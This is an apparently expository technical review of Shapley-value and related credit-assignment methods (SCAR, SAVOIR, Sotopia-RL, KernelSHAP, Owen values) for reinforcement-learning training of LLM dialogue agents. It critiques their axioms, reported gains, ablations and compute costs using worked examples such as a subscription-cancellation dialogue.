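Cao and colleagues prove that replacing the final reward with SCAR's credits doesn't change which policy is best, where a policy is the model's way of choosing what to write. SCAR gives the model the Shapley value of each piece of text as a reward when it finishes writing that piece. A developer can replace the whole final reward with these credits or only a fraction α of it. The credits sum to the final reward, so every possible reply receives the same total whatever α is, and every policy keeps the same expected total.

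A conversation's credits sum to v(all turns) − v(no turns), so the argument works only if the assistant can't influence v(no turns). With a single reply it can't, because removing the assistant's text leaves only the prompt. The same is true of the cancellation dialogue if each user reply is deleted along with the assistant's message. Only the user's opening request is then left, and it scores 2 whatever the assistant said afterwards.

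The argument fails if the developer deletes only the assistant's messages, because the user's remaining replies depend on what the assistant said. Suppose a user gets the right steps and just writes "ok". The conversation scores 8 and the judge gives the user's messages alone 2 points, so the credits total 8 − 2 = 6. Another assistant gives clearer steps, the user writes "Perfect, that worked, thank you!", and the conversation scores 9. The judge gives this user's messages alone 5 points, because the thanks suggest that the problem was solved. The better assistant's credits therefore total only 4. Training on these credits would favour assistants whose users don't say that they were helped, or whose users complain along the way but eventually get an answer.

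The second term may depend on the policy as long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant did in this conversation. When Li and colleagues train with Shapley credits, they compare each game with one in which every move is freshly drawn from the current policy. The result of the fresh game contains no information about the agent's moves in the real one, so subtracting it doesn't bias the update. GRPO subtracts the group's average score for a similar reason. But a developer must treat the second term as fixed during each update. Real and fresh games have the same average result, so if the second term changed with the policy, the expected total credit would be zero for every policy and there would be nothing to maximize.

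Even when the totals are right, Cao and colleagues' theorem guarantees less than it appears to, because training rarely uses the totals. Giving every turn the sum of all the credits would just restore the undivided score. A standard update instead gives each action the rewards from that point on, on the assumption that an action can't affect earlier rewards. Shapley credits violate this assumption, because a later turn can reduce an earlier turn's credit.

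Suppose the assistant has given the steps and at turn 3 can either say a short goodbye, which the judge ignores, or repeat the steps. The conversation scores 8 in both cases. The credits for turns 1 to 3 are 1, 5 and 0 with the goodbye, and 4/3, 7/3 and 7/3 with the repetition. Both sum to 6, but turn 3 gets more credit for the repetition, so a standard update would teach the model to repeat itself. PPO's critic can't correct this, because it predicts the average reward after turn 2 and the repetition's credit would still be above that average. The size of the bias in real training is unknown, and it may be small where later text rarely repeats earlier text.

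OSPO, which Nath and colleagues also claim preserves the best policy, uses the credits differently. It multiplies the GRPO result for the whole reply by each phrase's share of the credit, then scales the weights so that their average over the tokens equals the original result. This avoids favouring short replies, but it doesn't ensure that each part gets a sensible weight. Suppose the cancellation dialogue belonged to a group of even better conversations and had a GRPO result of −1. If its turns were equally long, the formula as written would weight them −0.67, −1.17 and −1.17. Training would discourage the correct steps more than the question because the steps had contributed more.

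### Respecting the order of the conversation

The symmetry axiom is the easiest to give up. Frye and colleagues replace the plain average over orders with a weighted one:

credit of turn i = Σ w(order) × [ rise in v when turn i joins in that order ]

The weights w are nonnegative and sum to 1. Frye and colleagues call the resulting credits asymmetric Shapley values. For any such weights, the credits satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom. Prefix differences are the extreme case that puts all the weight on the order in which the turns happened. Leave-one-turn-out credit isn't a case of this rule, since its credits don't sum to the gain.

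A developer can also rule out only some of the orders and weight the rest equally. For the cancellation dialogue this gives:

| Orders allowed | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 4/3 | 7/3 | 7/3 |
| Only the order of the conversation | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Only the reverse order | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Question before both sets of steps | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Steps before their repetition | 4/3 | 14/3 | 0 |

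The last row seems to divide the credit best. The question still earns credit for making the steps more useful, the first answer gets most of the points, and the repetition gets none. This division also avoids the two of the eight transcripts that contain the repetition without the original, since no allowed order produces them. Frye and colleagues recommend this approach when one input is known to determine another, so that all the credit goes to the source and none to the copy.

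Knowing which orders to rule out is difficult. Requiring the question to come before the steps seems just as reasonable, because the assistant used the user's answer, but it removes all of the question's credit. The order should be fixed between a message and its copy but left open between messages that depend on each other. Someone, or perhaps an LLM that reads the transcript, has to identify the copies, and any mistakes would directly affect the credits. Frye and colleagues warn that using the wrong causal relationships would negate the benefits of the method.

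Frye and colleagues tested strict time order with a neural network that detected epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity, each divided into 178 time steps. A seizure usually lasts longer than a second, so most of the steps carried much the same information. Ordinary Shapley values spread the credit across the whole recording, while with the steps in time order, credit fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. They also trained separate models on only the beginning of each recording and found that their accuracy closely matched the running total of the time-ordered credits. Strict order therefore measures what each step adds to the steps before it, as intended. In a conversation, it would credit whatever came first, including a vague early answer that a better one later replaced.

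*SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, ICLR 2026) applies a related idea to LLM training, in mathematics rather than dialogue. It credits the steps of a model's reasoning with sequential Shapley values, rearranging the steps into alternative chains of reasoning and measuring what each step contributes to them. Steps with zero credit are candidates for removal, which shortens the reasoning. Across seven benchmarks, SSVPO outperformed three methods that train only on the final result, including GRPO, and two that credit individual steps, including VinePPO. The largest gains were 11.6% in accuracy and 18.1% in tokens saved, along with a 1.6-fold improvement in reasoning efficiency over the unmodified methods. Typical gains were presumably smaller.

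The results show that averaging over arrangements can be practical in training, but dialogue is harder. A model can often do two independent calculations in either order, but a user can't answer "The annual one" before the assistant has asked about the plan, so many rearranged conversations would make no sense.

The credit rule also determines which turns are removed for having zero credit. In the cancellation dialogue, leave-one-turn-out credit would remove both copies of the steps, and prefix differences would remove the question. Ordinary Shapley values would remove nothing, because none of them are zero. Only the partial order in the last row of the table identifies the one turn that the assistant could have left out without loss.

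### The case for and against full symmetry

Symmetry makes most sense for turns that need each other. For the web form's address and code, 3 points each is easier to defend than the 0 and 6 that strict time order gives. In the key-and-door game, Li and colleagues found that picking up the key received about as much credit as opening the door five moves later, although it brought no immediate reward. With symmetry, the developer also doesn't need to know how the turns depend on one another, which is hard to judge in a long conversation.

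If repeating the answer helped because the user had missed it the first time, the score with both copies should be higher than the score with one, and the Shapley value would credit the difference without relying on the axiom. In the cancellation dialogue the two scores are the same, so this possibility doesn't justify giving the copies equal credit. The repetition gets its 7/3 entirely from orders in which it joins before the original. In those orders the assistant hasn't yet given the steps, but it had already given them when it wrote turn 3.

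A stricter judge makes the problem worse. Suppose it takes off a point whenever the transcript contains both copies, so that the full conversation scores 7 and turns 2 and 3 alone score 5. The Shapley credits are then 4/3, 11/6 and 11/6, so the repetition gets almost 2 points even though it made the conversation a point worse. Averaging only over orderings that put the original before its copy gives credits of 4/3, 14/3 and −1, which is what training needs. Equal credit is defensible for measuring how useful each message would be to someone reading the transcript, but not for training, at least where the assistant repeats itself.

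Another solution, suggested by Li and colleagues' simulation, is to keep the symmetric formula and put time order into the value function. When an earlier change in the game leads to a different situation, the policy chooses a new move instead of reusing the recorded one. In a conversation, the assistant would write a new turn 3 whenever turn 2 had changed. No transcript would contain the repetition without the message it repeats, so the repetition could never earn credit for supplying the steps first. When turns 1 and 2 are intact, the repetition would be compared with what the model would usually write at that point, and a pointless one would earn about zero or less.

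## Training on Shapley credits in negotiation and persuasion dialogues

SAVOIR, which Feng and colleagues published in April 2026, calculates Shapley credits for individual utterances and trains a model on them. It uses SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which two LLM agents play characters with private goals. In one scenario, the seller of a $20 item tracker wants more than $17.30 for it, and the buyer opens by offering $14. Other scenarios call for persuasion, cooperation or tact. When the conversation ends, an LLM judge, usually GPT-4o, grades each character on seven dimensions. The main one is goal completion, scored from 0 to 10. Researchers test on 90 scenarios or on SOTOPIA-Hard, a subset of 14 difficult ones.

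### Letting an LLM hand out the credit

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to assign credits in *SOTOPIA-RL*, the predecessor of SAVOIR. They collected conversations in which GPT-4o played both characters, then gave GPT-4o each complete conversation and one character's goal. GPT-4o rated how much each of that character's utterances affected the outcome, from 0 (no impact) to 3 (significant impact).

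They compared four rules for turning the final score into credits. For each rule, they trained a reward model to predict an utterance's credit from the conversation up to and including that utterance. They used these reward models in two ways. In training, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 replies to the same history, and GRPO reinforced the replies that the reward model scored above the group's average. In selection, the unchanged model wrote several replies and used the one with the highest predicted credit. The model had already learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations (behaviour cloning), which by itself gave a goal score of 6.76 on SOTOPIA-Hard.

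The table applies the rules to the cancellation dialogue, assuming the LLM gives the question a 2, the steps a 3 and the repetition a 0. The goal scores were measured on SOTOPIA-Hard.

| Rule | Credits for turns 1, 2 and 3 | Goal score after training | Goal score with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every utterance gets the whole score | 8, 8, 8 | 5.61 | 6.79 |
| One utterance gets the whole score | 0, 8, 0 | 6.64 | 7.07 |
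| Shares that sum to the score | 3.2, 4.8, 0 | 6.74 | 7.20 |
| Free scores, each at most the whole score | 5.3, 8, 0 | 7.21 | 6.97 |

After training, only the free scores beat behaviour cloning. Making the shares add up to the conversation score lost 0.47 points, probably because each utterance's credit then depends on how many useful utterances come later. If the assistant went on to give two more replies as useful as the steps, the steps' share would fall from 4.8 to 2.2, while their free score would stay at 8. A reward model that reads only the conversation so far can't predict this. With selection, however, the shares that add up did better by 0.23. The results therefore show that adding up wasn't the source of the improvement in training, but not that it does harm.

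Undivided scores did poorly, although they should work in principle. A reward model trained to predict the whole score estimates the average outcome after each utterance, and GRPO then subtracts the average over alternative replies, which gives the advantage that training needs. But the reward model had to learn this from conversations in only 100 scenarios, and it may have learned to recognise easy scenarios instead of good replies. The paper is also inconsistent about the rule, because the main text gives each utterance the whole score while an appendix divides the score by the number of utterances, which would reward anything that shortens a conversation.

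The finished system averages free scores for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, and reached 7.81. Weighting the same three dimensions unequally lowered the score to between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding a fourth dimension, believability, lowered it to 6.30. When the LLM rated each utterance after reading only the conversation up to that point, instead of the full conversation, the trained model scored 6.69. The reward model was given only the past conversation in both cases, so the benefit came from labels that took account of how the other character had reacted.

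GPT-4o's ratings broadly agreed with those of four people who rated the utterances in 20 dialogues. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.77, against 0.72 to 0.93 among the people themselves. GPT-4o scored the finished system 0.60 points higher than a version trained on goal credits alone, but human annotators scored it only 0.09 higher. GPT-4o's scores may have depended more on length than people's did, since the finished system's utterances averaged 77 words, against 52 for the goal-only version and 37 for behaviour cloning.

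### How SAVOIR computes its credits

Feng and colleagues object that an LLM's division of the score is not guaranteed to be fair, and that the LLM credits an utterance only for what happened afterwards in one conversation. SAVOIR therefore replaces the LLM's ratings with Shapley values and uses simulated endings instead of the observed one.

SAVOIR scores a coalition by having an LLM judge grade each simulated conversation and then combining the grades, with weights of 0.5 for goal completion, 0.3 for relationship and 0.2 for knowledge. Long dialogues have too many coalitions to simulate them all, so SAVOIR samples some and estimates the credits with KernelSHAP, a regression method.

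A worked example in the paper has Mia trying to finish a level of a video game while Benjamin wants help with a speech. Mia makes four utterances. She explains that she needs to win, promises to help afterwards, makes a more specific offer (five more minutes, then a detailed outline), and closes the deal. The paper lists five of the 16 coalition values:

| Mia's utterances kept | v(S) |
|---|---|
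| none | 5.0 |
| 2 (promise) | 6.8 |
| 3 (specific offer) | 7.5 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 6.8 |
| all four | 8.0 |

The Shapley credits are 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which sum to the gain of 3 points. The specific offer gets half of the total. Its credit falls between the 2.5 points it adds to an empty history and the 1.2 points it adds to the other three utterances.

An empty history scores 5.0 because the model playing Mia starts the conversation again and does moderately well. Similarly, if the specific offer is missing from the history, the simulated Mia may make a similar offer a moment later. The drop of 1.2 points then measures only the loss from having to make the offer again, including the risk that she won't, and the offer itself could be worth much more. The credits also depend on the skill of the model that writes the continuations, because a skilled model recovers from almost any gap and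 so shrinks every credit, whereas the same utterances look indispensable with a weak one.

Removing turns can still leave an incoherent history, although simulated continuations give the speakers a chance to repair it. If only Mia's last utterance remains, she proposes to get started on a deal that hasn't been made. Much of the resulting score then depends on how the simulated Benjamin handles the confusion.

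### Rescaling the credits

SAVOIR doesn't train on the Shapley values themselves. It first stretches the credits of each dialogue to run from 0 to 10:

rescaled credit = 10 × (credit − lowest credit) / (highest credit − lowest credit)

Mia's credits of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3 become 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. They now sum to 15, although the utterances together added 3 points. The table shows the same formula applied to the dialogues used earlier and to an invented negotiation that ended at 3, below the average of 5 for fresh attempts.

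| Dialogue | Shapley credits | Rescaled credits |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation, transcripts graded as they stand | 4/3, 7/3, 7/3 | 0, 10, 10 |
| Cancellation, transcripts continued to the end | 5/3, −1/3, −1/3 | 10, 0, 0 |
| Cancellation with a goodbye as turn 3, graded as it stands | 1, 5, 0 | 2, 10, 0 |
| Failed negotiation | −1, −0.7, −0.3 | 0, 4.3, 10 |
| Form address, then code | 3, 3 | undefined (0/0) |

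Efficiency fails in every row. In the first row, the useful question gets nothing and the pointless repetition gets the maximum. In the failed negotiation, every utterance did harm, yet the least harmful gets the same 10 as the best utterance in a successful one. The null player axiom fails because a turn that never affects the score gets whatever number zero maps to. Additivity fails because the scaling factor differs between dialogues. Only symmetry still holds, and the last section gave reasons to doubt that symmetry suits training. Feng and colleagues present the axioms as the main reason to prefer Shapley values to an LLM's judgement, but most of them don't hold for the numbers that SAVOIR trains on.

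Sotopia-RL similarly rescales the credits for each of its three dimensions to run from 0 to 1 before averaging them. If the lowest and highest credits used for rescaling come from the same dialogue, as the formula suggests, the conversation score cancels out, and identical ratings get identical credits whether the dialogue went well or badly.

Losing efficiency may not matter much in itself, because SAVOIR's training never adds up the credits of a conversation. Noise is a larger problem. In a three-turn dialogue, if the scores of simulated conversations have a standard deviation of 1 and each of the eight coalitions gets two continuations, each credit has a standard error of about 0.5. Even if none of the turns made any difference, the estimates might come out at −0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Rescaling would turn these into 0, 5.6 and 10, and the reward model would be trained as if one utterance had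 been decisive.

Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, handle the same problem in the opposite way, by ignoring small differences in goal score. They note that an LLM judge may give different goal scores to nearly identical dialogues. Their method scores several candidate replies and uses the goal scores only if these vary by more than a threshold. Otherwise it grades each reply on how well it follows a plan that the model wrote beforehand.

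The method credits each turn with a prefix difference, divided by the distance left to cover and mapped to a scale on which 0.5 means no progress. It multiplies this credit by a penalty for repeating the model's own previous message. In the cancellation dialogue, the question would earn 0.5, the steps 0.875 and the repetition close to 0, a more sensible order than 0, 10, 10. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o on goal completion by an average of 7.32%. The model also learned to plan before replying, so it isn't clear how much the credit rule contributed.

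### A reward model that can't see the future

The Shapley credit of an utterance depends on the whole conversation, including what came later. The reward model that learns these credits reads only the history and the utterance, because in training it has to score a reply as soon as the model writes it. SAVOIR fits the reward model by minimizing the squared error, and the best prediction under that measure is the average:

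predicted credit = E[ rescaled credit | history, utterance ]

In the cancellation dialogue, the question's rescaled credit is 2 if the conversation ends with a goodbye and 0 if it ends with a repetition. If each happens half the time, the reward model should learn to predict 1. This averaging is useful because the question shouldn't lose credit for something the assistant did two turns later.

It does not protect against a fault that depends only on the past, such as the credit for repeating the steps. The history already contains the steps when the assistant writes turn 3, so if transcripts are graded as they stand, the reward model learns to score repeating them 10 and saying goodbye 0. Simulated continuations remove this fault but give the correct steps the lowest score in the dialogue.

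The reward model can't learn the exact average either, since almost every history appears only once in the training data, followed by one utterance. To compare 16 replies, it has to infer from other conversations which kinds of reply tend to earn high credit. This probably blurs fine distinctions between credit rules but preserves broad ones, such as the advantage of a concrete offer over a vague one.

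When Feng and colleagues trained the reward model on 2,000 dialogues, the final model scored 6.23 on SOTOPIA-Hard with GPT-4o as partner. With 7,500 dialogues it scored 7.18. That difference of 0.95 is nearly twice SAVOIR's reported lead over Sotopia-RL, and it is what one would expect from noisy labels. However, the paper's training details describe the set as 7,500 labelled utterances instead of 7,500 dialogues, which would be several times less data.

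The credits are also fixed before reinforcement learning begins. They come from conversations between two copies of GPT-4o, but the model being trained has 7 billion parameters and makes different mistakes. An offer that GPT-4o can turn into an agreement may earn a high credit but be of little use to a model that can't follow it up.

### How large is the gain over Sotopia-RL?

On SOTOPIA-Hard with GPT-4o as partner, SAVOIR scored 7.18, 3% higher than its best competitor, GPT-4o itself, which scored 6.97. DSI, another method for training the same 7-billion-parameter model, scored 6.87, and Sotopia-RL scored 6.68. Feng and colleagues report a 7.5% improvement over the strongest baseline, but that figure compares SAVOIR with Sotopia-RL.

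The 6.68 is also lower than the result Yu and colleagues reported for their own system. The next table compares the goal scores.

| Test | SAVOIR | Sotopia-RL according to Feng and colleagues | Sotopia-RL according to Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-Hard, GPT-4o as partner | 7.18 | 6.68 | 7.17 and 7.39 |
| All 90 scenarios, GPT-4o as partner | 8.42 | 8.31 | 8.31 |
| SOTOPIA-Hard, self-play | 7.93 | 7.81 | 7.81 |
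| All 90 scenarios, self-play | 8.43 | 7.80 | 8.57 |

Yu and colleagues' figures in the two self-play rows come from conversations with the behaviour-cloned model, so they aren't strictly comparable with SAVOIR playing against itself. For SOTOPIA-Hard with GPT-4o as partner, Yu and colleagues give two results in separate tables. SAVOIR scores 0.01 above the lower result and below the higher one.

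Feng and colleagues say that they reproduced Sotopia-RL with its official code under the same limits on computing power as their own method. That is a fair comparison and could explain a lower score, but a fresh run would be unlikely to match published figures to two decimal places, as the second and third rows do. The 7.80 in the last row is the score that Yu and colleagues published for behaviour cloning, before any reinforcement learning. The largest improvement that Feng and colleagues claim over Sotopia-RL, 8.1%, is in this row, so it seems to rest on the wrong baseline.

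An independent rerun suggests that Sotopia-RL is weaker than its published results indicate. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 259 scenarios from a related benchmark, with four different models as partners. Averaged over the partners, Sotopia-RL achieved its goal 48.6% of the time and the behaviour-cloned model 47.4%, but Sotopia-RL was slightly worse at preserving the relationship. Yu and colleagues had found that Sotopia-RL scored more than a point out of 10 higher than behaviour cloning. The benchmark and partners differ, so this doesn't refute their result, but it makes Sotopia-RL a weaker baseline for SAVOIR to beat.

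The same experiments included a method that uses no counterfactual dialogues. After each utterance, an LLM writes a few yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, such as progress towards the goal and attention to the relationship. The utterance's credit is a weighted average, across the six qualities, of the share of criteria it meets. Training on these credits and on the final outcome reached 52.3% with the same base model. Wang and colleagues criticize SAVOIR for assigning credit after the fact, which they consider insufficient when a speaker's priorities change during a conversation. Their results on this benchmark don't include SAVOIR, so they don't directly test that criticism.

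### The ablation

Feng and colleagues tested the two parts of their method separately, again on SOTOPIA-Hard with GPT-4o as partner:

| Variant | Simulated continuations | Shapley values | Goal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-RL | no | no | 6.68 |
| Continuations only | yes | no | 6.89 |
| Shapley values only | no | yes | 6.96 |
| SAVOIR | yes | yes | 7.18 |

They conclude that both parts help and that the gains add up. The third row is hard to interpret. According to the paper, this variant uses the final score of the real conversation, instead of simulated continuations, as v(S) for every coalition. Adding a turn then never changes the value, so every Shapley credit is 0. Setting v(no turns) to 0 wouldn't help, because all turns would then get equal shares. Either way, the rescaling formula divides zero by zero, and the reward model has nothing to learn.

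The score of 6.96 must therefore have come from something else. Perhaps the judge graded each shortened transcript as it stood, as in the cancellation example. That would be a reasonable variant, and simulating continuations would then have added 0.22 to the score. If the variant ran as described, the model improved by 0.28 over Sotopia-RL without any information about which utterances mattered, and gains of that size are noise.

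The second row credits each utterance with v({i}), the value of keeping only that utterance. This leaves out how utterances combine, but it can produce the same labels as the full method. In the cancellation dialogue, the three single-turn scores of 2, 6 and 6 rescale to 0, 10 and 10, as do the Shapley values. The 0.29 difference between this variant and the full method is thus the best available estimate of what Shapley averaging adds once continuations are in place. No variant combined the continuations with leave-one-turn-out credits or prefix differences, either of which takes far fewer simulations. The ablation therefore can't show that Shapley values are better than these simpler counterfactual rules.

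Differences of 0.2 to 0.3 are also small for this benchmark. Yu and colleagues report two results for the same system with the same partner that differ by 0.22. Feng and colleagues tried other weights for goal, relationship and knowledge and got scores from 6.98 to 7.18, which they take as a sign of robustness. But equal weighting, which scored 6.98, lowered the score by 0.20, about as much as removing the continuations did. A few repeated training runs of each variant would show whether the order in the table is real.

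### Other partners and human judges

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partner, SAVOIR scored 6.64 and Sotopia-RL 6.54. Feng and colleagues say this confirms that Shapley credits transfer to stronger partners, but a lead of 0.10 is within the variation just described. SAVOIR's score was lower still with Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 5.9, a 10.7% drop) and Gemini 3 Pro (about 5.5, a 17.8% drop). Feng and colleagues suggest that training with a fixed set of partners doesn't prepare a model for more capable ones. The credits may have the same weakness, since an utterance that wins over one simulated partner earns high credit even if a shrewder partner would have ignored it.

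SAVOIR's advantage is clearest in the human study. Five expert annotators assessed conversations from the 14 SOTOPIA-Hard scenarios. They rated how strategic the replies were on a five-point scale, and SAVOIR averaged 4.06, compared with 3.41 for Sotopia-RL. They also compared the scores that the two reward models gave to individual utterances, and judged SAVOIR's fairer in 67.1% of comparisons and Sotopia-RL's in 15.7%. When asked which model better identified utterances that set up later success, they chose SAVOIR in 62.9% and Sotopia-RL in 15.7%.

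These percentages fit 70 comparisons, one per annotator and scenario, in which annotators preferred SAVOIR on fairness 47 times and Sotopia-RL 11 times. A margin that wide is unlikely to be chance, even though the five annotators' judgments of the same conversation aren't independent. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

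The paper's examples suggest what the annotators may have been responding to. In one, Sophia has back pain and asks her partner for separate beds just after he offers extra pillows and a firmer mattress. Other reward models score her message highly because it is polite. SAVOIR's gives it a middling score because the request may hurt him. Simulated continuations can capture this effect because they include his reaction, and the relationship score counts towards the credit.

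The annotators compared the outputs of trained reward models, which had already averaged the credits over many conversations. Their preference is good evidence that SAVOIR's complete procedure produces more plausible scores than the rerun of Sotopia-RL. It doesn't show whether Shapley values caused the improvement, because the study didn't include a reward model trained on simulated continuations without Shapley values.

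## What each method costs to compute

The compute a credit rule needs depends on how many versions of the conversation must be scored and how much each one takes to score. The table lists the number of scores, or calls, needed for a conversation with n assistant turns.

| Credit rule | Calls | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-turn-out | n + 1 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| Prefix differences | n + 1 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
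| Shapley values, all coalitions | 2ⁿ | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Shapley values, M = 10 sampled orders | M(n − 1) + 2 | 32 | 72 | 152 |
| Resampling, 8 continuations per turn | 8n | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| SAVOIR, 2 continuations per coalition | 2 × min(12n + 2, 200) | 100 | 196 | 388 |

The resampling row assumes four continuations after the actual turn and four with a fresh turn in its place, as in the earlier example. Attention redistribution needs only one reading of the conversation.

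A call in the first four rows can take little compute, because the scorer reads a shortened transcript and returns a number. Each call in the last two rows is a whole rollout. Simulating a conversation with 16 assistant turns from the start means generating about 32 messages, so one rollout can take more compute than all 17 scoring calls that leave-one-turn-out credit needs. The definition of v(S) determines whether a Shapley value requires scoring calls or rollouts. Exact Shapley values for eight turns are practical if a reward model reads 256 transcripts, but much less so if each of the 256 values needs its own simulations.

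The compute needed for resampling also grows faster than the call counts. A continuation from turn t has to generate all the later turns, so early turns take more compute than late ones. If each continued conversation is as long as the original, four continuations of each kind per turn require 4n² assistant messages. That is 256 messages for eight turns and 1,024 for sixteen, plus about as many from the simulated user.

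### Sampling the orders

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is permutation sampling, which averages over M random orders of the turns instead of all of them. Each order needs only n − 1 new scores because all orders share the first score, v(no turns), and the last, v(all turns). The credits sum to the full gain for any M.

For four turns, ten orders would need 32 scores when only 16 different coalitions exist, so the developer might as well score them all. For longer conversations, sampling orders takes far fewer scores than scoring every coalition, but the estimates are rough. In the cancellation dialogue, turn 2 raises the score by 6, 0, 4, 4, 0 and 0 in the six possible orders. The average of these values, 7/3, is the turn's true credit. Their standard deviation is 2.4, so an average over ten random orders has a standard error of about 0.8, even if the judge is perfectly consistent.

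Following each random order with its reverse reduces the sampling error here. A turn that joins before its duplicate in one order joins after it in the other, so its high and low values tend to offset each other. Turn 2's average over an order and its reverse is always 2 or 3. Five such pairs need as many calls as ten separate orders but reduce the standard error to about 0.2.

### KernelSHAP

Permutation sampling uses each score to estimate the credits of only two turns, the one that just joined and the one that joins next. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, prefer KernelSHAP because it uses every score to estimate every credit.

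KernelSHAP treats the credits as the coefficients of a regression. It assumes that the score of a coalition is roughly v(no turns) plus the credits φ of the turns in it, and finds the credits with the smallest weighted squared error:

minimize Σ k(S) × [ v(no turns) + Σ φᵢ − v(S) ]²

k(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

The outer sum runs over every coalition except the empty and the full one, the inner sum runs over the turns in S, and C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The credits must also satisfy efficiency. Covert and Lee (2020) explain in *Improving KernelSHAP* that with these weights, known as the Shapley kernel, the solution over all coalitions is exactly the Shapley value.

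With three turns, every weight is 1/3, and the best fit to the cancellation dialogue again gives credits of 4/3, 7/3 and 7/3. The fit is poor because it only adds credits together, so it can't represent turns that depend on each other. It predicts 5.7 for the question and the steps together, but the judge scored them 8.

With 16 turns, the developer has to fit the regression to a sample of coalitions. Covert and Lee draw each coalition with probability proportional to k(S), then run an ordinary regression that weights every draw equally. Multiplying by k(S) again would apply the weight twice. The 16 coalitions that contain a single turn should together count 4.3 times as much as the 12,870 coalitions that contain eight. Weighted twice, they would count about 14,600 times as much, and the middle sizes would have almost no effect on the fit.

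The general correction is to divide each coalition's weight by the probability of drawing it. Olsen and Jullum derive a version for software that keeps each distinct coalition only once. If p is the chance of drawing a coalition on one attempt and L is the number of attempts, its weight should be proportional to

p / [ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ ]

The denominator is the probability that the sample includes the coalition at least once. Uncorrected kernel weights reportedly did poorly unless the sample contained nearly every coalition. The best corrected method tested needed 5–50% fewer scores than the popular SHAP software to reach the same accuracy, in tests on models that predict from tabular data.

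*Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) also divides by the sampling probability, and derives the best probability of drawing each coalition size for its estimator. For Shapley values, the probability of drawing size s is proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)), whereas Covert and Lee's is proportional to 1/(s(n − s)). With 16 turns, size 1 is about twice as likely to be drawn as size 8, compared with 4.3 times as likely under Covert and Lee's probabilities.

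They also prove how many calls are enough. The number grows in proportion to (n/ε²) × log(1/δ), where ε is the combined error of all the credits (the square root of the sum of their squared errors) and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Suppose a judge grades a 16-turn conversation from 0 to 10, and the developer wants a typical error of half a point per credit with 95% confidence. Their formula gives about 8,600 calls. Scoring every coalition would take fewer calls than that for conversations of up to about 13 turns. The guarantee holds even for the worst-case scoring function, so ordinary conversations probably need far fewer calls, but it doesn't justify a budget of one or two hundred.

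Pairing helps here too. Covert and Lee suggest scoring each sampled coalition together with its complement, the turns it leaves out. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that this improves KernelSHAP. Li and colleagues show that pairing reduces their own estimator's error if the product of the two scores is positive on average, which is always true when the judge gives only positive grades.

The developer also doesn't have to fix the number of calls in advance. Covert and Lee estimate the uncertainty during sampling, and the variance is inversely proportional to the number of draws. A developer can therefore stop early on an easy dialogue and use the saved calls on a difficult one.

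### Owen values

Dividing the turns into groups also reduces the number of calls. To compute a turn's credit, called its Owen value, the developer tries different subsets of the turn's own group but includes or leaves out each other group as a block. Cao and colleagues use Owen values in SCAR with nested groups of phrases or sentences, which reduces the number of reward-model calls from 2ⁿ to roughly n².

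In dialogue, the groups could be the topics of a conversation. Suppose 16 assistant turns cover four topics with four turns each. Each coalition splits at most one topic and includes or omits the others whole, so there are 464 coalitions to score instead of 65,536. Fewer transcripts also have gaps scattered throughout, which may matter as much as the smaller number of coalitions.

Cao and colleagues describe Owen values as an approximation to Shapley values, but the two wouldn't converge with more calls, because the grouping changes the credits. In the cancellation dialogue, grouping the question with the first set of steps gives credits of 1.5, 2.5 and 2, while grouping the two sets of steps gives 1, 2.5 and 2.5. Both sum to 6, but neither matches the Shapley values of 4/3, 7/3 and 7/3. A developer who uses Owen values therefore needs a reason for the groups besides saving calls.

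### SAVOIR's budget

SAVOIR scores min(12n + 2, 200) coalitions for each dialogue, where n is the number of utterances being credited. It always includes the empty set, the full set, each utterance alone and each set with one utterance missing, which makes 2n + 2. It draws up to 10n more at random, favouring very small and very large coalitions.

Feng and colleagues say that a typical dialogue with n = 16 needs 98 coalitions and about 196 simulated conversations. But their formula gives 194 coalitions and 388 conversations for n = 16, and 98 coalitions for n = 8. They probably counted both speakers' turns. Their dialogues have 10 to 20 turns in all, so a 16-turn dialogue contains eight utterances by the agent that receives credit.

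The formula also gives too many samples for short dialogues. With five utterances it gives 62 coalitions when only 32 exist, and with six it gives 74 when there are 64. Scoring every coalition would take fewer simulations in both cases and would remove the sampling error. Even with eight utterances, exact values would take only 2.6 times as many simulations as the estimate.

A more serious problem is that SAVOIR seems to apply the size weighting twice. Feng and colleagues favour very small and very large coalitions when sampling, then multiply by k(S) in the regression, and describe no correction. Suppose the code follows the published formulas and draws the additional coalitions in proportion to k(S) from the sizes in between. With eight utterances, the coalitions that contain one utterance or all but one would then get about 65% of the regression's weight instead of 44%. With 16 utterances,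 they would get 91% instead of 32%. The SHAP software avoids this by scaling up the weights of the sampled coalitions to account for the ones it didn't draw.

A regression fitted only to those extreme coalitions credits each utterance with the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds to all the others, plus a constant that is the same for every utterance. A developer could calculate this from 2n + 2 coalitions for n utterances, or 18 for eight. The published account isn't reliable enough to settle what the code does. For instance, the worked example with four utterances lists a weight of 0.33 for single-utterance coalitions, but the formula gives 0.25.

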